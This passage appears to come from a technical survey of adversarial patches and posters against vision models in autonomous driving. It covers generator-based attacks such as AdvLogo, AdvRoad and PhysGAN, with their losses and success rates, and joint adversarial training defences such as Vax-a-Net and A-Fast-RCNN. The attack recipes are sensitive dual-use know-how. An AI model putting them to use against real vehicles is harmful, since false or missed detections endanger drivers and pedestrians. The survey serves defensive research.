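*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still searches over pixels directly. It combines total variation with losses for object confidence and class. It computes the confidence and class losses on two detectors and cuts out parts of the patch during training so that the attack does not depend on one small area.

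None of these terms makes a patch look ordinary to people. A discriminator can do that, as in UEA. Another way is to start from a real picture and penalise changes to it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) does this with a generator that attacks image classifiers. It uses one penalty for differences in pixels and another for differences in the features that a separate network extracts.

### Searching the inputs of a finished generator

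An attacker can also take a generator that already makes realistic images and search for an input whose output fools the detector. The generator's weights stay fixed, and only z changes. Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020), in *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, did this with a GAN that draws company logos. They looked for logos that a traffic sign detector would report as a prohibitory, mandatory or danger sign. Their loss has two terms:

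$$L = -\sum_{i} \log \Pr\big[d(B_i) = c\big] + \kappa\, D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

The sum runs over the detector's candidate boxes B_i in an image that contains the logo. It falls as the detector d becomes more confident that the boxes show the chosen sign c. The other term keeps the logo natural. The GAN learned to draw from random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the distribution Q, and its output looks artificial for inputs that stray far from this. P is the normal distribution that best fits the current numbers in z, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which gives

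$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \log\frac{1}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2+\mu^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

The penalty is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and rises to 0.81 if the search doubles the spread to σ = 2.

Within 2,000 steps, the search succeeded in 67% of attempts against one Faster R-CNN model and 76% against another, but only 5% against an SSD model. Random transformations had raised the success rate by 10%. Of the logos made for the first Faster R-CNN model, 64% also fooled the second and 17% fooled SSD.

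Kotuliak and colleagues printed nine logos, each 20 centimetres wide, on an office printer and photographed each from six positions. The six logos made for the Faster R-CNN models fooled their intended detector in 34 of 36 photographs, always with a confidence of at least 84%. The three made for SSD fooled it in 8 of 18. The detectors found no sign in photographs of two ordinary logos. The test was small, but people would hardly notice such a logo on a van or shopfront.

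The search does not need the detector's gradient, so it can be run as a black-box attack. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) adds random noise to z many times, feeds the resulting patches to the detector and uses its outputs to estimate which way to move z.

More realistic patches are usually somewhat weaker. Pavlitskaya and colleagues compared patches at a fixed place in the image, trained to stop YOLOv3 from detecting nearby people, cars and bicycles. The average precision for people was 80.3 without a patch and 28.4 with an ordinary pixel patch. Two patches from a pre-trained GAN, BigGAN, lowered it to 32.0 and 39.3, and a patch trained together with a smaller GAN lowered it to 46.0. A plain black square lowered it to 55.2. The square also cut overall mAP from 43.8 to 4.2, and the best attack cut it only slightly further, to 3.4, so mAP is of very little use in this comparison. The pre-trained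 GANs' flower pictures also drifted towards black during the search, but random changes of brightness and contrast largely prevented this.

*AdvLogo* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text prompt. With the prompt "a dog, 8k", the method searches for a picture of a dog that hides a person from the detector. The search changes the starting noise and the vector for an empty prompt, which the model uses alongside the real prompt. The vector for the real prompt stays fixed, so the picture still shows a dog. The search minimizes the average squared confidence of the detector's boxes. Squaring makes it concentrate on confident detections, since a box at 0.9 adds 0.81 to the sum and one at 0.3 adds only 0.09.

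Changing the starting noise directly spoils the picture, so Miao and colleagues change its frequency components and cap the size of each change. Each component spreads over the whole noise pattern. Computing the gradient through every denoising step would take a lot of computation, so they approximate it by treating the model's noise predictions in the later steps as constants.

The next table compares AdvLogo with a pixel patch and an earlier GAN patch, NAP. The first number in each cell is the mAP of the detector the patch was made for, and the second is the average mAP of six other detectors. Each detector's output on clean images counts as 100.

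| Detector attacked | Pixel patch | NAP | AdvLogo |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 5.7 / 39.5 | 38.1 / 62.0 | 37.6 / 44.1 |
| YOLOv5 | 13.4 / 51.4 | 70.1 / 59.3 | 18.7 / 40.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 8.6 / 28.8 | 44.1 / 55.4 | 38.9 / 54.9 |

For all seven detectors in the study, the pixel patch was the strongest attack on the detector it targeted. On the other detectors, AdvLogo beat NAP in all seven cases and the pixel patch in three. Part of the effect comes from covering the person, since even an unmodified picture of a dog lowered the average on the other detectors to 73.9.

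AdvLogo held up better than pixel patches against Segment and Complete, a defence that finds patches in an image and removes them. The defence raised the average mAP on the other detectors by 3.0 to 19.4 points for pixel patches, but by at most 1.2 points for AdvLogo.

### AdvRoad: posters that look like road

The earlier *PhysGAN* (Kong, Guo and colleagues, 2019) attacked networks that turn camera video directly into a steering angle, rather than object detectors. Its generator takes features of a short video and produces an altered advertising sign, while a discriminator compares it with the original sign. The attack loss, β·exp(−l/β), falls as the steering error l grows, and β sets how quickly it levels off. In a drive-by test, a printed sign shifted the steering angle by up to 19 degrees, mostly in the last frames, when the sign was large in the image. In another test, a person steered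 a car by hand at 5 miles per hour according to the computed errors, and it reached the kerb in 10 seconds.

*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) presents AdvRoad, which generates 2-by-4-metre posters that lie flat on the road and look like its surface. A 3D detector uses camera images to place boxes in the space around the car, and the posters are meant to make it report a vehicle where there is none. A car that acts on this false detection might brake suddenly or swerve.

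To teach the discriminator what roads look like, the team photographed them from a drone and cut out more than 2,000 pieces of road surface. The generator turns random numbers n into a poster and minimises

$$L_G = L_{style} + \lambda\, J\big(F_\theta(R(x, G(n), t)),\, y^*\big)$$

L_style falls as the discriminator becomes more confident that the poster is real road. F_θ is the 3D detector, J is the loss that normally trains it, and y* is a false label that marks a vehicle where the poster is. Minimising J therefore trains the generator to make posters that the detector mistakes for vehicles. The training images have their real objects masked out so that this part of the loss depends only on the invented vehicles. R draws the poster at a random position t on the road, using the camera's geometry to get the perspective right.

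After this training, AdvRoad freezes the generator and adapts the poster to a particular scene:

$$n_{i+1} = n_i - \alpha\, \nabla_{n_i} J\big(F_\theta(R(x, G(n_i), t)),\, y^*\big)$$

It takes 30 such steps and keeps n close to its starting point so that the poster still resembles road.

Wang, He and colleagues tested AdvRoad on nuScenes, a driving dataset with six cameras per car. They ran white-box attacks on three detectors, each with two backbones. They placed posters 7 to 10 metres in front of or behind the car, two in each of 1,000 frames, for 2,000 attempts per detector. An attempt succeeded if the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre with a confidence above 0.1, which is a low threshold. The table gives success rates in percent. The last two columns are for a generator trained without the discriminator's loss and for AdvPoster, an earlier poster made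 by searching directly over pixels.

| Detector and backbone | No poster | Photo of a vehicle | AdvRoad | Generator without realism | AdvPoster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet50 | 1.5 | 30.4 | 62.6 | 80.3 | 91.0 |
| BEVDet, Swin-T | 1.2 | 25.7 | 60.2 | 86.7 | 91.8 |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet50 | 1.2 | 45.1 | 49.1 | 79.0 | 86.9 |
| BEVDet4D, Swin-T | 1.2 | 23.4 | 39.1 | 86.8 | 92.7 |
| BEVFormer, ResNet50 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 44.5 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
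| BEVFormer, Swin-T | 1.5 | 20.9 | 37.3 | 74.9 | 83.9 |

Making its posters look like road lowered AdvRoad's success rate by 18 to 48 points compared with the generator that ignored realism. On one detector, AdvRoad did only 4 points better than a flat photograph of a vehicle. Under a stricter rule, which counted a detection only if it was within half a metre of the poster's centre, its success rates were between 8% and 29%.

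These rates also include the search for each scene. On BEVDet with ResNet50, posters straight from the generator succeeded in 23.4% of attempts, compared with 62.6% after the search. When the generator had learned only to imitate road, searching its inputs gave 26.7%. Neither attack training nor the search works well alone, and the fast, single-pass version of AdvRoad has a much lower success rate than the headline figure.

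The discriminator also keeps the posters varied. When trained without the discriminator's loss, the generator produced nearly the same poster whatever random numbers it received. Hu and colleagues used mutual information to address the same problem.

Posters made to attack one detector had only modest success against others. The team chose the ten most effective of 500 posters made for one model and tested them on the others. Those made for BEVDet with a Swin-T backbone succeeded in 25.5% of attempts on BEVDet4D with the same backbone and in 10.5% with ResNet50. For posters made for BEVFormer, the success rate on the BEVDet models was as low as 2.4%.

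For a physical test, they trained a detector for their own camera and printed a poster on cheap banner fabric. The poster caused the detector to report a false vehicle in 49% of frames in sunlight, 28% in shade and 20% indoors. Wrinkles and partial covering had less effect, with rates of 40% and 44%. The road-like pattern depends on accurate colours, so changes in light and printing weaken it more than they weaken AdvPoster's vivid pattern. They did not test in rain or darkness, where they expect both posters to do poorly.

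Two defences reversed the ranking of AdvRoad and AdvPoster. Training the detectors for two more epochs with the posters added to the training data cut AdvPoster's success rate to below 2%, while AdvRoad's stayed at about 20%. The other defence used a separate network to find posters and mask them out. On BEVDet with ResNet50, it left AdvPoster's success rate at 19.7% and AdvRoad's at 32.4%. The retraining test favours AdvRoad somewhat, because the detector was tested on the same pixel poster it had trained on, and an attacker could have made a new one. Still, a detector can memorise a single poster more easily than it can learn the varied posters that a generator keeps producing.

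## Training the detector and the generator together

The generators behind UEA and AdvRoad trained against fixed detectors. Joint training updates the detector as well, so each network trains against a recent version of the other. Two papers from 2017 introduced versions of this idea, one to help classifiers resist attacks and the other to help detectors find partly hidden objects. In later experiments, the outcome depended heavily on the details. Some jointly trained classifiers withstood PGD better than classifiers trained on PGD, while another misclassified almost every image under the same attack.

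### The alternating procedure

Joint training needs a detector with weights θ, a generator with weights φ, and images with their true boxes and classes. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a small batch of images x with their true labels y.
2. Freeze the detector. Attack the batch with the generator, compute the detector's loss on the attacked images, and change φ to raise that loss. Do this k times.
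3. Freeze the generator. Attack the batch again, and change θ to lower the detector's loss on the clean and attacked images, using the true labels for both.
4. Move on to the next batch.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \eta_G \nabla_\phi L(\theta,\, x+\epsilon G_\phi(x),\, y)$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_D \nabla_\theta \big[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda L(\theta,\, x+\epsilon G_\phi(x),\, y)\big]$$

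where η_G and η_D set the size of each network's steps. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, write the whole game as one formula:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda L(\theta,\, x+\epsilon G_\phi(x),\, y)\big]$$

The number λ is the weight of the attacked images relative to the clean ones, and Wang and Yu set it to 1. The last layer of their generator keeps every output between −1 and 1, so no pixel changes by more than ε. A patch attack pastes the patch into the image instead of adding it to the pixel values.

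This resembles the earlier min-max formula for adversarial training, but the "max" is now over the generator's weights instead of over each image's perturbation. One set of weights has to serve every image, so

$$\max_\phi \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\, x+\epsilon G_\phi(x),\, y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Joint training lowers the left side, but the right side, which is the loss under the best attack on each image, can stay high. Wang and Yu argue that the left side is closer to what a black-box attacker can achieve, because such an attacker also cannot fit the perturbation to the detector's weights.

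In an ordinary GAN, engineers keep the generator and discard the discriminator, which can do no better than chance at identifying real images if training goes perfectly. In joint training, the detector takes the discriminator's place, and engineers keep it. The generator's images must increase the detector's errors while staying within the limit, but they don't have to be realistic. The "min" and "max" are also swapped because the detector is trained to minimize L, which measures its errors, whereas the discriminator in the GAN formula is trained to maximize its objective.

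### Generative Adversarial Trainer

Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, applied this procedure to a classifier of thumbnail-sized photographs. Their generator never receives the photograph itself. Its input is the gradient Δ of the true class's probability F(x)_y with respect to the pixels. Where FGSM keeps only the sign of such a gradient, this generator learns how to turn it into a perturbation. It minimises

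$$L_G = F(x+G(\Delta))_y + c_g \,\|G(\Delta)\|_2^2$$

The first part of the generator's loss is the probability that the classifier still gives to the true class, and the second part penalises large perturbations. The penalty weight c_g has to be chosen carefully. Suppose the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and a perturbation with a squared size of 2 lowers this to 0.2. With c_g = 0.1, the attack has a loss of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, which is lower than the loss of 0.9 for leaving the image alone. With c_g = 0.5, its loss is 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2, so leaving the image alone is better. Lee and colleagues report that the generator produces only empty perturbations when c_g is too high, and crude, very strong ones when it is too low.

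The classifier's loss gave equal weight to clean and attacked images, and the two networks took turns training, one step each (k = 1). Lee and colleagues reasoned that the generator would stay close to its best attack if the classifier changed slowly enough. That makes their settings a little odd, because the classifier's learning rate was a thousand times the generator's.

Joint training raised accuracy on clean images from 77.5% to 80.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in 10 classes, and from 44.3% to 50.4% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Training on FGSM attacks gave 78.1% on CIFAR-10 and 45.2% on CIFAR-100. Lee and colleagues suggest that the generator helps because it adapts the strength of the attack to each image. They deliberately used a small network, which leaves more room for improvement than a larger one.

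The classifier also resisted attacks better than the one trained on FGSM, whether the attack used the classifier's own gradient or came from another network. But these tests used a one-step attack, so they don't show how the classifier would do against PGD. Training took three to four times as long as with FGSM. Wang and Yu also point out that the generator's input depends on the classifier's weights and that the two networks optimise related but different losses, so they are not playing a single min-max game.

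### A-Fast-RCNN: hiding and rotating features

In *A-Fast-RCNN*, Wang, Shrivastava and Gupta (2017) instead used joint training to show an object detector objects hidden in ways so rare that even a large dataset may not contain them. They trained two networks to create such cases as the detector learned, one that hides parts of an object and one that rotates them.

The networks do not change any pixels. Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN, gets its candidate regions from a separate algorithm and converts the features inside each region into a grid of fixed size. With AlexNet as the backbone, this grid has 6 by 6 cells with 256 values in each. The two networks alter this grid before the detector classifies the region. If X is the grid, C the true class and A(X) the altered grid, their loss is

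$$L_A = -L_{cls}\big(F_c(A(X)),\, C\big)$$

where F_c is the detector's class output. This is the detector's classification loss with the sign reversed, so whatever makes the object harder to classify lowers L_A.

The masking network scores each of the 36 cells. Training then blanks 12 of the 18 highest-scoring cells, chosen at random to add variety. Because the gradient cannot pass through this random choice, Wang and colleagues checked which masks substantially lowered the detector's scores and used those as examples for the masking network to imitate.

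The masking network needed pre-training. First the detector trained alone for 10,000 steps. The researchers then slid a window over each object's feature grid, a third of the grid's width and height, and recorded where blanking the cells inside it raised the detector's loss most. The masking network trained for another 10,000 steps to predict these positions, while the detector stayed frozen. After that, the two trained together.

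The rotation network splits the 256 values into four groups and sets a separate angle for each, so that different features of the object turn in different directions. When it set only one angle, it often used the largest allowed. The limit is 10 degrees either way, because otherwise the network could turn objects upside down. Gradients pass through a rotation, so this network could learn directly from the detector's loss. One of the two images in each batch stayed unaltered to keep the detector from adapting too closely to the altered features.

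With VGG16 as the backbone, the two networks together raised mAP from 69.1 to 71.4 on VOC 2007 and from 66.4 to 69.0 on VOC 2012. On VOC 2007, masking alone reached 71.0 and rotation alone 69.9. The gains varied by class. Average precision rose by 9.7 points for potted plants and 7.1 for bottles, but only 3.2 for people and 0.4 for cars, and it fell by 1.9 for boats.

The table compares ways of hiding features during training, with AlexNet on VOC 2007.

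| Features hidden during training | mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 57.0 |
| Random cells | 57.3 |
| Worst window, found by trying every position | 57.7 |
| Masking network, frozen after pre-training | 57.5 |
| Masking network, trained jointly | 58.5 |

The frozen masking network did slightly worse than a search over every position, because only the search responded to the current detector. Letting the masking network continue to learn added a full point. These differences are small, but they support the central idea of joint training, that the attacker has to adapt as the detector changes.

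Wang and colleagues measured accuracy only on ordinary photographs, and their networks altered internal features that an attacker on the street could not change directly, so the results don't show that the detector resists a deliberate attack. Robustness to partly hidden objects might still help a driver more often than robustness to attack, since pedestrians step out from behind parked cars every day. Online hard example mining, which trains more on the real examples the detector handles worst, is a simpler way to make a detector robust to hidden objects. It scored 69.9 on VOC 2007 and 69.8 on VOC 2012, behind the adversarially trained detector on the first and slightly ahead on the second.

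In 2022 two high-school students, Kumar and Kim, applied joint training to traffic signs in *Applying adversarial networks to increase the data efficiency and reliability*. They trained a sign classifier on images from a GAN and reported an 18% increase in accuracy on a small model car driving around a track, and 30 minutes of simulated driving without a collision.

### A game with two features

A detector trained jointly with a generator can learn to resist that generator and still be open to other attacks. Suppose, for example, that a detector scores cars by two features, shape and texture, and reports a car when the score is positive. A normal car has the value 1 for both features. With weights of 0.2 for shape and 0.8 for texture, its score is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0.

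The generator learns to lower texture by 2, from 1 to −1. The score becomes 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the detector misses the car. The detector then trains on the attacked cars, and its weights change to 0.8 for shape and 0.2 for texture. Under the same attack, the score is now 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the detector finds the car again.

But suppose another attacker shifts shape by −1.5, which the generator never does. Shape falls to −0.5, and the score is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 = −0.2, so the detector misses the object. The old weights would have given 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 = 0.7. Training removed one weakness but created another that doesn't show up in the detector's loss against the generator.

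| Weights (shape, texture) | No attack | Texture −2 | Shape −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If the generator switches to shape and the detector trains only on the new attack, the weights may return to 0.2 and 0.8, restarting the cycle. The weights in the last row withstand either attack, although by narrow margins. Training favors these weights only if it includes both attacks.

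### Cycling and repetition

In *Machine vs Machine*, Hamm and Mehra (2017) observed this kind of cycling in a classifier of handwritten digits. They attacked the classifier with FGSM, retrained it on a mix of clean and attacked digits, attacked the retrained classifier, and so on for 80 rounds. The table gives error rates in percent when the attack could change each pixel by up to a tenth of the full brightness range.

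| Classifier | Attack from round 1 | Attack from round 2 | New attack on this classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 93.3 | 21.5 | 93.3 |
| After round 1 | 1.1 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| After round 2 | 90.4 | 1.0 | 84.0 |
| After round 80 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 13.1 |

After the second round, the classifier had lost nearly all its resistance to the first attack. It improved over 80 rounds, but only against attacks of the same type. Hamm and Mehra trained a small attack network, which received each digit and its true label, against the classifier from round 80, and it raised the error rate to 100%. A digit classifier trained jointly with an attack network held up fairly well against FGSM, with an error rate of 9.6%. On CIFAR-10, however, gradient attacks were very effective against classifiers trained this way, so training on learned attacks does not reliably protect against gradient attacks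 either.

Object detectors can forget in a similar way. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, hardened YOLOv10 in five rounds against patches that hide people. They searched for the patches pixel by pixel, without a generator. When each round used three new patches and dropped the old ones, each new detector did worse than its predecessor against the patches from the round before. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set solved this problem, but every hardened detector recovered only part of its accuracy against newer patches. When training kept the old patches, patches from later rounds also tended to do more damage than the first ones, even to 21 other YOLO models that had played no part in the training. A single patch took about 3.5 hours to compute, and they could not run enough rounds to find out whether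 the process eventually stabilizes.

Cycling can occur even in a very simple game. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, give the example f(x, y) = xy, where the defender chooses x to make f small and the attacker chooses y to make it large. At (0, 0) neither can gain by moving alone. If both take steps of size s, their updates are

$$x \leftarrow x - s\,y, \qquad y \leftarrow y + s\,x$$

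and the squared distance from (0, 0) becomes

$$(x-sy)^2 + (y+sx)^2 = (1+s^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

The two players' distance from the solution grows slightly with each step, so they circle it and never reach it. Starting from (1, 0) with steps of 0.0001, their path looks like a circle.

Both Wang and Yu and Hamm and Mehra counter this by adding a penalty to the defender's objective F:

$$F(\theta, \phi) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\big\|\nabla_\phi F(\theta, \phi)\big\|^2$$

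The penalty is large when a small change in the generator would greatly increase the loss, so it pushes the defender towards weights for which the generator's next step would raise the loss only slightly. In the example, the gradient of xy with respect to y is x, so the defender minimises xy + γx²/2 and its update becomes x ← x − s(y + γx). The new term pulls x towards 0, and for small steps the path spirals in to the solution if γ is larger than s.

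In practice the benefit varied. In Hamm and Mehra's digit experiments, the penalty cut the error rate under a newly trained attack network from 89.7% to 36.4% with the largest perturbation, a fifth of the brightness range. It made little difference with perturbations half that size or smaller, and on CIFAR-10 the two versions performed similarly.

Attacks can also become repetitive, as they did when AdvRoad's generator trained without a discriminator. Baytaş and Deb (2021) say in *Robustness-via-Synthesis* that PGD can have the same problem, because it tends to push images in similar directions until they reach the limit ε. Lee and Na propose their faster patch search partly to reduce this repetition, and report that its patches cover a broader range of a detector's weaknesses.

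But variety within a single round may matter less than expected. Wang and Yu tried a generator that received only the class label, so it could produce only ten perturbations at a time, one for each class. The classifier trained against it kept 37.7% accuracy under PGD, compared with about 33% for classifiers trained against two generators that received the whole image. The ten perturbations could still change during training, which may have provided enough variety.

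### Weak generators and the comparison with PGD

Joint training can also stall because the generator is too weak. Wang and Yu found that their classifiers became too strong for the generator when both took one training step at a time. The generator then appeared unable to improve, although a few more steps would have made it stronger. Wang and Yu trained the generator for five steps per classifier step, or 25 for handwritten digits, all on the same batch of images. The schedule and step sizes seemed to matter more than the generator's design.

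With these settings, joint training compared well with PGD training on CIFAR-10. The jointly trained classifier had 91.1% accuracy on clean images and 44.3% under a ten-step white-box PGD attack. The PGD-trained classifier had 75.3% on clean images and 41.2% under attack, and an undefended one had 91.6% and 1.3%. The small lead under attack did not hold in another set of runs with four generator designs, where joint training's accuracy under PGD was between 33.4% and 37.7%. PGD training also did better on handwritten digits, with 92.9% against 87.1% for joint training.

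The advantages on clean images and against black-box attacks are more convincing. When the PGD attack came from a separate, undefended classifier, the jointly trained model got 79.5% right and the PGD-trained model 74.2%. The jointly trained model's accuracy fell to 66.7% when the attacker trained a substitute the same way as the target. Wang and Yu suggest that keeping the training method secret may therefore help, though a carmaker can hardly rely on secrecy.

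Jiang and colleagues tested how much information the generator needs. One version received only the image. Another also received the gradient of the classifier's loss, as in Generative Adversarial Trainer. A third used the gradient twice, first to produce a perturbation and then to refine it. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the time for one pass through the training images. All attacks are white-box.

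| Attack used in training | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.30 | 47.04 | not reported | 1,311 |
| Generator, image only | 94.53 | 0.01 | not reported | 294 |
| Generator, image and gradient | 85.84 | 51.17 | 47.72 | 618 |
| Generator, two gradient steps | 85.35 | 54.32 | 52.12 | 805 |

Training against a generator that received no gradients gave no protection against PGD. When the generator received gradients, training against it gave higher accuracy than PGD training and took about half as long, because the generator needs one or two gradients per image and PGD needed ten. The CIFAR-10 accuracy figures for PGD training come from earlier work by Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, Jiang and colleagues trained the PGD model themselves and found the same ranking. Accuracy was 23.8% with PGD training, 28.7% with the one-gradient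 generator and 31.0% with the two-gradient generator.

The 0.01% is hard to reconcile with the 44.3% that Wang and Yu obtained from a generator that also received only the image. The two groups used different classifiers. Wang and Yu also gave their generator extra steps, added the gradient penalty and trained on clean images alongside the attacked ones. Jiang and colleagues report that their image-only version was unstable in training. Any of these could explain the gap, and no experiment has tested them separately.

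Baytaş and Deb disagree that the generator should receive the gradient. They concluded in 2021 that training on generated attacks had so far fallen short of the best gradient-based training. They reasoned that a generator given a single image or its gradient may settle on one subtle perturbation around that image, and that perturbations are weaker when both networks train only on the classification loss. Their own generator takes only random numbers as input. It learns to maximize the difference between the classifier's internal features for attacked and clean images, while the classifier learns to minimize it. They report robustness comparable to that of several gradient-based methods and better accuracy on clean images, so the generator's objective may matter as much as its input.

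All these comparisons used classifiers of small images. A generator that improves as quickly as one of these classifiers may not improve as quickly as a detector that works on full camera frames.

### Attacks that destroy the object

Adversarial training assumes that the true label stays correct after the attack. A generator that can change too much will break this assumption, because the easiest way for it to prevent a detection is to erase the car from the picture. In the two-feature game, shifting both features by −2 turns the car into (−1, −1), which scores −1 for any pair of positive weights that add up to 1. The picture may then contain nothing that looks like a car, and training the detector to report one would teach it to report cars on empty road.

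*Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic*, by Matyasko and Chau, shows this with handwritten digits. Adding a top stroke to a 1 makes it a 7. A classifier that then answers 7 is right, but adversarial training would mark it wrong. Matyasko and Chau also object to using the same ε for all images, because some images are much closer than others to another class.

A-Fast-RCNN's masking network, for example, sometimes hid the wheels of a bicycle, and the detector trained against it then labeled a wheelchair as a bicycle, a mistake the ordinary Fast R-CNN did not make. The 10-degree limit on rotation prevents a similar problem.

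Patches can distort training even when the person beneath them remains visible. Bayer and colleagues placed a patch on each person in the training images with a probability of 25%. They warn that if patches appear too often, the detector may treat the patch as part of what a person looks like and report people where there are none. The detector doesn't become robust if patches appear too rarely.

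### Gradients that mislead the attacker

A network can also appear robust because its gradient is no longer useful, a problem known as gradient masking. Suppose we multiply the first detector's weights in the two-feature game by 100, to 20 and 80, and convert the score into a confidence between 0 and 1 with the usual S-shaped function. A normal car now scores 100, where the curve is so flat that a computer rounds the gradient to zero. FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow, and a generator that learns through this gradient stops improving. The old texture shift still works, however, because it lowers the score to 20 − 80 = −60. Joint training could then appear to have converged even though the detector is as vulnerable as it was at the start.

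Gradient masking has several warning signs. A one-step attack may do more damage than a multi-step one, or a black-box attack more than a white-box one. Random changes may find errors that the gradient search misses, and even unlimited perturbations may fool the network less than 100% of the time. Jiang and colleagues checked for each of these signs and found none. In one test they tried 100,000 random perturbations on each CIFAR-10 image, and the classifier trained with one gradient kept 82.7% accuracy, far more than under PGD.

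Even so, the choice of attack affected their results considerably. A smaller version of their generator, which shrinks the image internally to save time, produced a classifier with 53.0% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but 42.7% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, another gradient-based search. Their main version showed no such gap. They also tested adversarial interpolation training, which pushes an image's features towards those of another image and softens its label. Its accuracy was 75.3% under 20 steps of PGD, 67.8% under 100 steps and 61.7% under 100 steps of Carlini–Wagner. Replacing the fixed attack in this method with a learned one raised these figures to 80.9%, 79.2% and 73.5%, but accuracy was still more than seven points lower under the strongest attack than under 20 steps of PGD.

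## A patch generator against a detector: the 2021 Surrey experiment

Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2021), in *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, trained a patch generator jointly with full-size object detectors. The University of Surrey team had developed the method for image classifiers a year earlier. Most patches of one kind that the team had made to attack the original detectors failed against the detectors trained this way. Most of this protection disappeared when the team made new patches to attack the newly trained detectors.

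### Vax-a-Net, the version for classifiers

Training on patches needs a steady supply of them, and the searches available in 2020 took several minutes per patch. *Vax-a-Net* (2020) replaced the search with a generator that takes less than a second. Its inputs are random numbers z and a vector c that marks the class to imitate. The first of its five layers turns these into a 4 by 4 grid, and each later layer doubles the width, which gives a patch of 64 by 64 pixels. The generator minimises

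$$L_G = \mathbb{E}\big[J\big(f(A(G(z,c), x, l, t)),\, c\big)\big]$$

A pastes the patch into the photograph x at position l with a random rotation and size t. J is the negative log of the probability that the classifier f gives to a class, here the false class c. The classifier minimises

$$L_f = \mathbb{E}\big[J\big(f(A(G(z,c), x, l, t)),\, y\big) + J(f(x), y) + 2J(f(w), c)\big]$$

where y is the true class and w is a genuine photograph of class c. The first two terms train the classifier on attacked and clean images. Without the last one, it could resist patches that imitate a wallaby just by never answering "wallaby", even for a real one.

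The generator trained alone until about 80% of its attacks on the training images succeeded. Training then alternated between the generator and the classifier on every batch. The generator's learning rate was 5,000 times the classifier's, whereas in Generative Adversarial Trainer the classifier had the higher rate.

The team tested three classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One of them, VGG-19, got 69.2% of clean images right, but 4.1% when a patch from a pixel-by-pixel search covered a tenth of the image. After hardening, it got 64.2% right with patches made on the original classifier and 41.0% with new patches made on the hardened one. When patches covered a quarter of the image, these figures fell to 49.5% and 14.7%. At the smaller size, the new patches produced the class they imitated in 5.3% of images, compared with 91.0% before hardening, so most of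 the remaining errors were other wrong answers.

The team also printed a patch that imitates a pot pie and took 126 photographs of it on or near everyday objects. The original VGG-19 classified 84 of the photographs as "potpie" and identified the real object in 9. The hardened VGG-19 classified 5 as "potpie" and identified the real object in 71. The team tested both classifiers with the same patch, which it had probably made using the original.

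### From classifiers to detectors

The team hardened three detectors already trained on COCO: Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector RetinaNet, and Mask R-CNN, which extends Faster R-CNN to outline each object as well. The patches had to make a detector report an object where there was none. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) had developed this attack in *APRICOT* by modifying ShapeShifter, the stop sign attack mentioned earlier.

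The generator has the same basic design as before. It takes 100 random numbers and a vector with one entry for each of COCO's 80 classes, and returns a patch of 64 by 64 pixels. The next step pastes the patch at a random position, scales it to between 5% and 25% of the image area and rotates it by up to 20 degrees either way. For a patch p = G(z, c), the generator's loss is

$$L_G = L\big(A(p, x, l, t),\, C(l, t, c)\big) + \mathrm{Print}(p) + \mathrm{TV}(p)$$

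L is the loss that normally trains the detector, and C is a false label that puts an object of class c where the patch is. The other two terms are the usual penalties on unprintable colours and rough patterns. The detector minimises

$$L_D = L(x, y) + L\big(A(G(z,c), x, l, t),\, y\big)$$

with the true boxes and classes y in both terms. For example, if the generator pastes a cat patch into a photograph of a car, its loss falls when the detector reports a cat at the patch. The detector's loss falls when it reports the car and nothing else. Both networks minimise the same function L, but with different labels, so this isn't quite the single min-max game of the previous section. The detector's loss has no separate term for genuine objects of the imitated class. The clean COCO photographs already contain real cats and people, so it probably needs none.

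The generator first trained alone for 270,000 "epochs", then both networks trained for another 270,000, taking turns at each step. Both used a learning rate of 0.0001. An epoch normally means a full pass through the training set, and COCO's has 118,287 images, so each phase would have processed about 32 billion images. The team probably meant iterations, which process one batch each. The documentation of two detection libraries supports this reading. PaddleDetection gives the standard training schedule as 90,000 iterations of 16 images each, and MMDetection's *Benchmark and Model Zoo* gives it as 12 epochs. At that batch size, 270,000 iterations would be three standard schedules, or about 36 passes through COCO. Vax-a-Net's 500 "epochs" of pre-training are also implausible as full passes, since ImageNet has 1.2 million training images and the hardening took two to three hours.

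### Results with old and new patches

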